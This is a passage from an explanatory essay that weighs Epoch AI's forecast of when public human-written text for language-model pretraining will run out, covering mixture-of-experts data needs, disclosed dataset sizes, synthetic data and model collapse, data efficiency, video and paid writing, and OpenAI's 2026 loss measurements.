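for a run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which Nesov thought would be possible in 2026. The run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in Epoch's base case would need 1,400 trillion. Repetition would not fully close that gap. Nesov suggests 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, but by the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues this is worth only about 970 trillion fresh ones.

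The argument is a problem for Epoch's base case because it applies even without overtraining. A developer who only wants the best model for the compute would need 12 times as many tokens per active parameter as Epoch assumed. If compute grows 5-fold a year, full use would come about a year and a half earlier, in 2026 or 2027.

Later work supports the direction of the effect. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted a similar law to its own training runs and found that, at every compute budget, the optimal sparser models had fewer active parameters and reached a lower loss. Fewer active parameters at equal compute mean more training tokens. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged. If so, sparsity shifts the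 date once and doesn't make demand grow faster afterwards.

The size of the shift is less certain, because the factor of six comes from one set of experiments and Nesov applies it to far larger runs. The best ratio also depends on what the model is for. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work in which coding benefited more from extra data and factual questions more from extra parameters.

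### What developers have disclosed

Some developers publish the size of their training sets, so we can compare the forecast with actual growth. The trend column below starts from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and grows 2.4-fold a year. The figures come from Epoch AI's database and the developers' reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Date | Tokens (trillions) | Trend (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter |
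|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 30 | 36 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 36 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 45 | 480 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 48 | 720 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 100 | 670 |

The largest disclosed training datasets followed the trend almost exactly for the first year, but they have stopped growing since. The trend implies about 150 trillion tokens by late 2026, more than four times the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model released in August that was trained on only 12.5 trillion. If the largest disclosed datasets started growing 2.4-fold a year again now, from 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 400 trillion in the autumn of 2029.

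Moonshot's recent reports suggest that efficiency is one reason developers can manage without more text. The company chose Kimi K2's training algorithm partly because it helps the model learn more from each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that changes in architecture, training and data made the newer model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2.

These figures don't all count the same thing. Epoch's database is meant to count each distinct token once, as Our World in Data (2026) explains, while developers often report how many tokens a model processed during training, including repeats. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, while Nesov gives 40 trillion. The compute listed for Scout matches 40 trillion tokens processed, so 30 trillion is probably the size of the dataset. The difference is small for DeepSeek-V4, whose corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens and whose Pro model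 processed 33 trillion. Tokens also vary in length. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers.

Not all of this is human text. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes Alibaba as saying that Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens include synthetic data. Llama 4's dataset includes images and video. DeepSeek removed mass-produced, automatically generated text from its web data but added recordings of AI agents at work. Each dataset therefore contains less human text than its total size, but these figures don't show how much less.

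Without the gain from repetition, the effective stock is only about 100 trillion tokens. A developer following Epoch's trend would have used all of those tokens by about mid-2026 and then relied on repeating them until 2028. The largest disclosed datasets are about a third the size of that stock.

### Did the 100x case happen?

Judged by tokens per parameter, some models were heavily overtrained. By the rule for dense models, Qwen3-235B was overtrained by about 82x, and DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, with 32 trillion tokens and 13 billion active parameters, by 123x. But these training runs were too small to use up the text. Even the larger V4-Pro took only about $10^{25}$ FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. The dense rule also overstates how far sparse models are overtrained. If Nesov's 240 tokens per active parameter is optimal for a model as sparse as V4-Pro, then V4-Pro is overtrained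 by less than 3x.

Epoch AI's database lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. That would be three times the trend, but the figure is probably an estimate based on compute. The model has about 5 billion active parameters, and dividing the listed $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by six operations per active parameter gives about 160 trillion tokens. Such an estimate doesn't distinguish unique tokens from repeated ones or human text from synthetic, and it would also count any compute that OpenAI spent on later stages of training. The entry is therefore weak evidence that anyone has collected 150 trillion tokens of human text.

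The largest runs matter most for the forecast, and their developers disclose the least about their data. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of their trend because neither developer had published a dataset size. They estimated about 13 trillion tokens from the models' compute, assuming compute-optimal training. The same calculation for Grok 4 gives about 41 trillion tokens, close to the largest disclosed datasets. At 5x overtraining, the estimate would be 91 trillion, which a developer could reach by repeating a dataset like Qwen3's two or three times. At 100x, it would be about 400 trillion, as much as the entire effective stock.

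## Synthetic data and other ways past the limit

Models could keep improving even if a training run uses all the public human text, because developers can also train on text written by models, train on images and video, pay people to write new text, or help models learn more from each token. This is the usual rebuttal to Epoch's forecast, and Epoch largely agrees with it. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers will probably overcome the bottleneck, and they consider synthetic data one of the most promising ways to do so. They doubt only that public human text can sustain scaling beyond this decade. Critics who point to synthetic data are therefore mostly disputing how much the date matters, not how Epoch calculated it.

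Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, was more pessimistic in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He predicted the end of pretraining as we know it (pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet. According to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he said "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more". Low (2024) reports that he still thought existing data could take AI further.

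Sutskever and Epoch hardly disagree about supply, since Epoch also expects the web to grow slowly. But even if the supply has stopped growing, that doesn't mean developers have used it up. Meta's largest training set that year was about a sixth the size of Epoch's estimate of usable web text.

### How model collapse works

Models can generate enough text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. The concern is how training on such text affects models.

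Model collapse can happen when each model is trained only on text written by the previous one. Suppose a fact appears once in every million sentences that people write, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those sentences can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. More rare facts are lost in each generation, so the text becomes more uniform. Models also make mistakes, which later models learn as if they were true and then add to.

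Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The models degraded much less when the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

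In the main version of this experiment, each generation's data replaces the last. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if the synthetic data is added to the human data instead. They could work out the answer exactly for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If $E_1$ is the first model's error, then after $n$ generations

$$E_n = nE_1 \ \text{(replacing)}, \qquad E_n = E_1\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E_1 \ \text{(adding)}$$

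When each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds the full amount of new error. When the synthetic data is added to the earlier data instead, the $n$-th batch is only $1/n$ of the total, so it adds only $1/n^2$ as much squared error, and the total squared error stays below 1.65 times the original. The team found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. Loss rose over the generations when they replaced the data and stayed flat or fell slightly when they added to it.

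Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they still have their old crawls of human text and can add synthetic text to them. But a bounded error only means that the synthetic text does limited harm, and a developer who has run out of new human text needs synthetic text that improves the model.

*Strong Model Collapse*, by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, analyses regression models trained on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data and finds that even 1% synthetic data can eventually stop larger datasets from improving the model. For example, if 1% of the training answers share the same error, a model that averages over all of them keeps about 1% of that error, however large the dataset is. The remaining error can be very small, though, and the argument applies only if nobody removes the bad data.

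Calling both results "collapse" is confusing, because in one the models descend into nonsense and in the other they only stop improving. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in the research literature, some of which conflict. Their *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* argues that the most alarming predictions rest on conditions that don't match how developers train models. This seems right for the catastrophic version. The milder version matters more for Epoch's forecast, because a data shortage would also stop models from improving. Its severity depends on how the developer makes the synthetic data.

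### Rewriting, inventing and checking

The most cautious method is to have a model rewrite existing human text, for instance by turning an article into questions and answers. Moonshot tested this by training an early version of Kimi K2 on original or rewritten Wikipedia text, then asking it short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewritten versions. The underlying articles were the same each time, so rewriting mainly helped the model learn more from them. However, Moonshot rewrote each body of text at most twice for the real training run.

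*BeyondWeb* (2025), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports larger gains from rewriting. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture that included rewritten web pages needed about 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text, a 7.7-fold advantage. Some of that gain must come from better page selection, because the ordinary text was only lightly filtered. The advantage over a strong rival synthetic dataset was 2.7-fold.

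A model can also write new text from scratch, such as textbook chapters on a list of topics. Feiyang Kang and colleagues compared this with rewriting existing text by training more than 1,000 models on different mixtures (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). Models trained only on generated textbooks did worse than those trained on web text. Models trained only on rewritten text did no better than those trained on web text, but models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets.

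If that speed-up held for the largest models, they would need only about 7 to 13% as much natural text, and full use would come two to three years later. That is far from certain, because the largest of these runs used about 200 billion tokens. It makes sense that invented textbooks did worse, because a generator can recombine what it has learned and pass that on to a weaker model, but it can't add new information about the world without an outside source.

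Mathematics and code offer such a source, because a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained this way without human-written solutions at that stage. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The checks add information by identifying which attempts were right.

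Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without additional web text. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues saw promise in synthetic data for problems with checkable answers, citing AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems purely from synthetic data. They were less sure that the approach would carry over to ordinary language, where answers are harder to check. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that developers are also quickly running out of checkable tasks hard enough to train on.

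### Learning more from each token

Epoch also expects developers to need less data for the same result. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold a year. They don't know how much of this comes from using data more efficiently, but suggest that the data savings might be enough to make up for the shortage. Under the compute-optimal rule, a 2.5-fold saving in compute corresponds to a 1.6-fold saving in data. Demand for data has been growing 2.4-fold a year, so savings at that rate would offset about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

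Developers might save more text by using extra compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford investigated how good a model can get from just 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Making more passes over the data or enlarging the model eventually made the results worse, because the model started memorising the data. The team prevented this with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, at about 30 times the usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with enough compute, this combination matches what the standard method would achieve with 5.2 times the data.

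The standard method in that comparison already repeats its data, so the gain comes on top of the repetition counted in Epoch's effective stock. A fivefold gain would delay full use of the stock by nearly two years. However, the usable web is about 500,000 times larger than the experiment's dataset, and compute will still be a constraint for any developer training at $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. The team also trained a single model, an eighth the size of the group, that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the method need not make the finished model expensive to run.

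Epoch was much less hopeful about data selection. Villalobos and colleagues call its gains modest, citing Marion's pruning experiments and another study in which selection was worth about 20% more data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) seems to contradict this. Patel and Han collected a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models.

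A compute-optimal run of that size needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 dataset had about 9 billion. The gain must therefore have come mostly from better text, not more of it, which is strong evidence that curation matters for small models.

The 12-fold saving in compute that Patel and Han found is weaker evidence against Epoch's projection than its size suggests, because it is equivalent to only about 3.5 times as much data, which would move the date by less than a year and a half. Much of the improvement also came before Epoch made its estimate, which already assumes good filtering. Patel and Han measured everything that changed in public datasets over six years, including how developers extract text from web pages, while Epoch was judging what further selection could add.

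The result may also not hold for large models such as Grok 4, which used 50 million times as much compute as these runs. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit from careful selection because they have so little capacity, whereas large ones can learn what is useful from almost any data. A developer who filters strictly at that scale also has to repeat the remaining data dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger, messier dataset. The experiment doesn't test whether synthetic data can fill the gap. If it can't, Patel and Han write, the main driver of progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

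### Images, video and paid writers

Villalobos and colleagues thought images and video would barely change the date when human-generated text runs out. To compare images with text, they counted each image as 30 tokens. This is roughly the geometric mean of one study's estimate of at least about three tokens and the hundreds that image models often use. At 30 tokens each, ten years of the world's photographs, including the many unpublished ones, come to about 300 trillion tokens.

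For video, Epoch started with YouTube, where users upload about a trillion seconds a year. It treated each second as one image, which should give 300 trillion tokens over ten years, but the paper gives 100 trillion, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. The paper then scales this up using YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to get 1,350 trillion tokens for all video. The stated inputs would give about 4,300 trillion.

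The correction matters less than it seems to. If images and video were as useful as raw web text, token for token, they would delay full use by 1.6 years on Epoch's figures and 2.6 years on the corrected ones. But 30 tokens a second is a generous rate, because Villalobos and colleagues note that the useful part of a video may be mostly speech, which can't exceed 4 or 5 tokens a second. At 3 tokens a second, ten years of YouTube uploads would hold about 30 trillion tokens, even with constant speech.

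The supply of video could grow quickly if needed. Manufacturers made seven billion image sensors in 2020, and a year of continuous recording on all of them would produce over 1,000 times the existing stock of video. Astronomy and genomics produce even more data, equivalent to perhaps a million trillion tokens, but it is noisy and highly repetitive. It is unclear whether a language model would learn much from any of this data.

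Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They dismiss this as uneconomical for general training text. Their calculation overstates the output by assuming no days off. But they understate its value by comparing it with all the raw text in Common Crawl, since commissioned text should need much less filtering. Seventy trillion words is about 88 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the usable text on the web. If developers trained on it as many times as Epoch assumes, it would delay full use of the stock by only about eight months.

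Developers increasingly buy specialised data, paying experts to write difficult tasks and record how they do their work. willdepue puts spending with data vendors at about $7 billion a year, excluding the labs' own efforts, and predicts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. That would approach the cost of the typists Epoch considers. willdepue argues that much of the experts' knowledge was never on the web, so no gain in efficiency could extract it from existing text. If so, some kinds of data are already scarce, and counting public tokens won't reveal the shortage.

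### What the 2026 loss figures show

If developers had run short of useful text and found no substitute, their models' ability to predict text should be improving more slowly. OpenAI published rare measurements of this ability in November 2026, when its chief scientist proposed using them to compare progress between developers (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). They give the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

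In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the measurements for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that progress sped up about sevenfold in February 2026, when the yearly fall in log-perplexity went from about 0.022 to 0.156. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in which Anthropic's loss also falls over time.

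This makes it hard to argue that pretraining had already stopped producing gains. It is much weaker evidence about the supply of human text, because OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase. Synthetic data works well for code, since programs can run it and check the results. Raschka notes that some gains in pretraining may come from choosing how much code to include. A model could therefore get much better at this test while the supply of good prose ran down. Newer models were probably also trained on more recent code, which would help them with software that was missing from older models' training data.

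The slow years before 2026 are ambiguous too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A shortage of data could explain this, but gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, neither the plateau nor the sudden improvement had much to do with data. The measurements may also be unreliable, since OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period and the test set is small.

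Raschka would like to see the same measurements plotted against training compute. That would help separate the effects of better methods and data from those of higher spending, though it wouldn't show how much of the data was human-written. Epoch's median date for full use of human-written text is 2028, so its forecast didn't imply that progress would have slowed by 2026.
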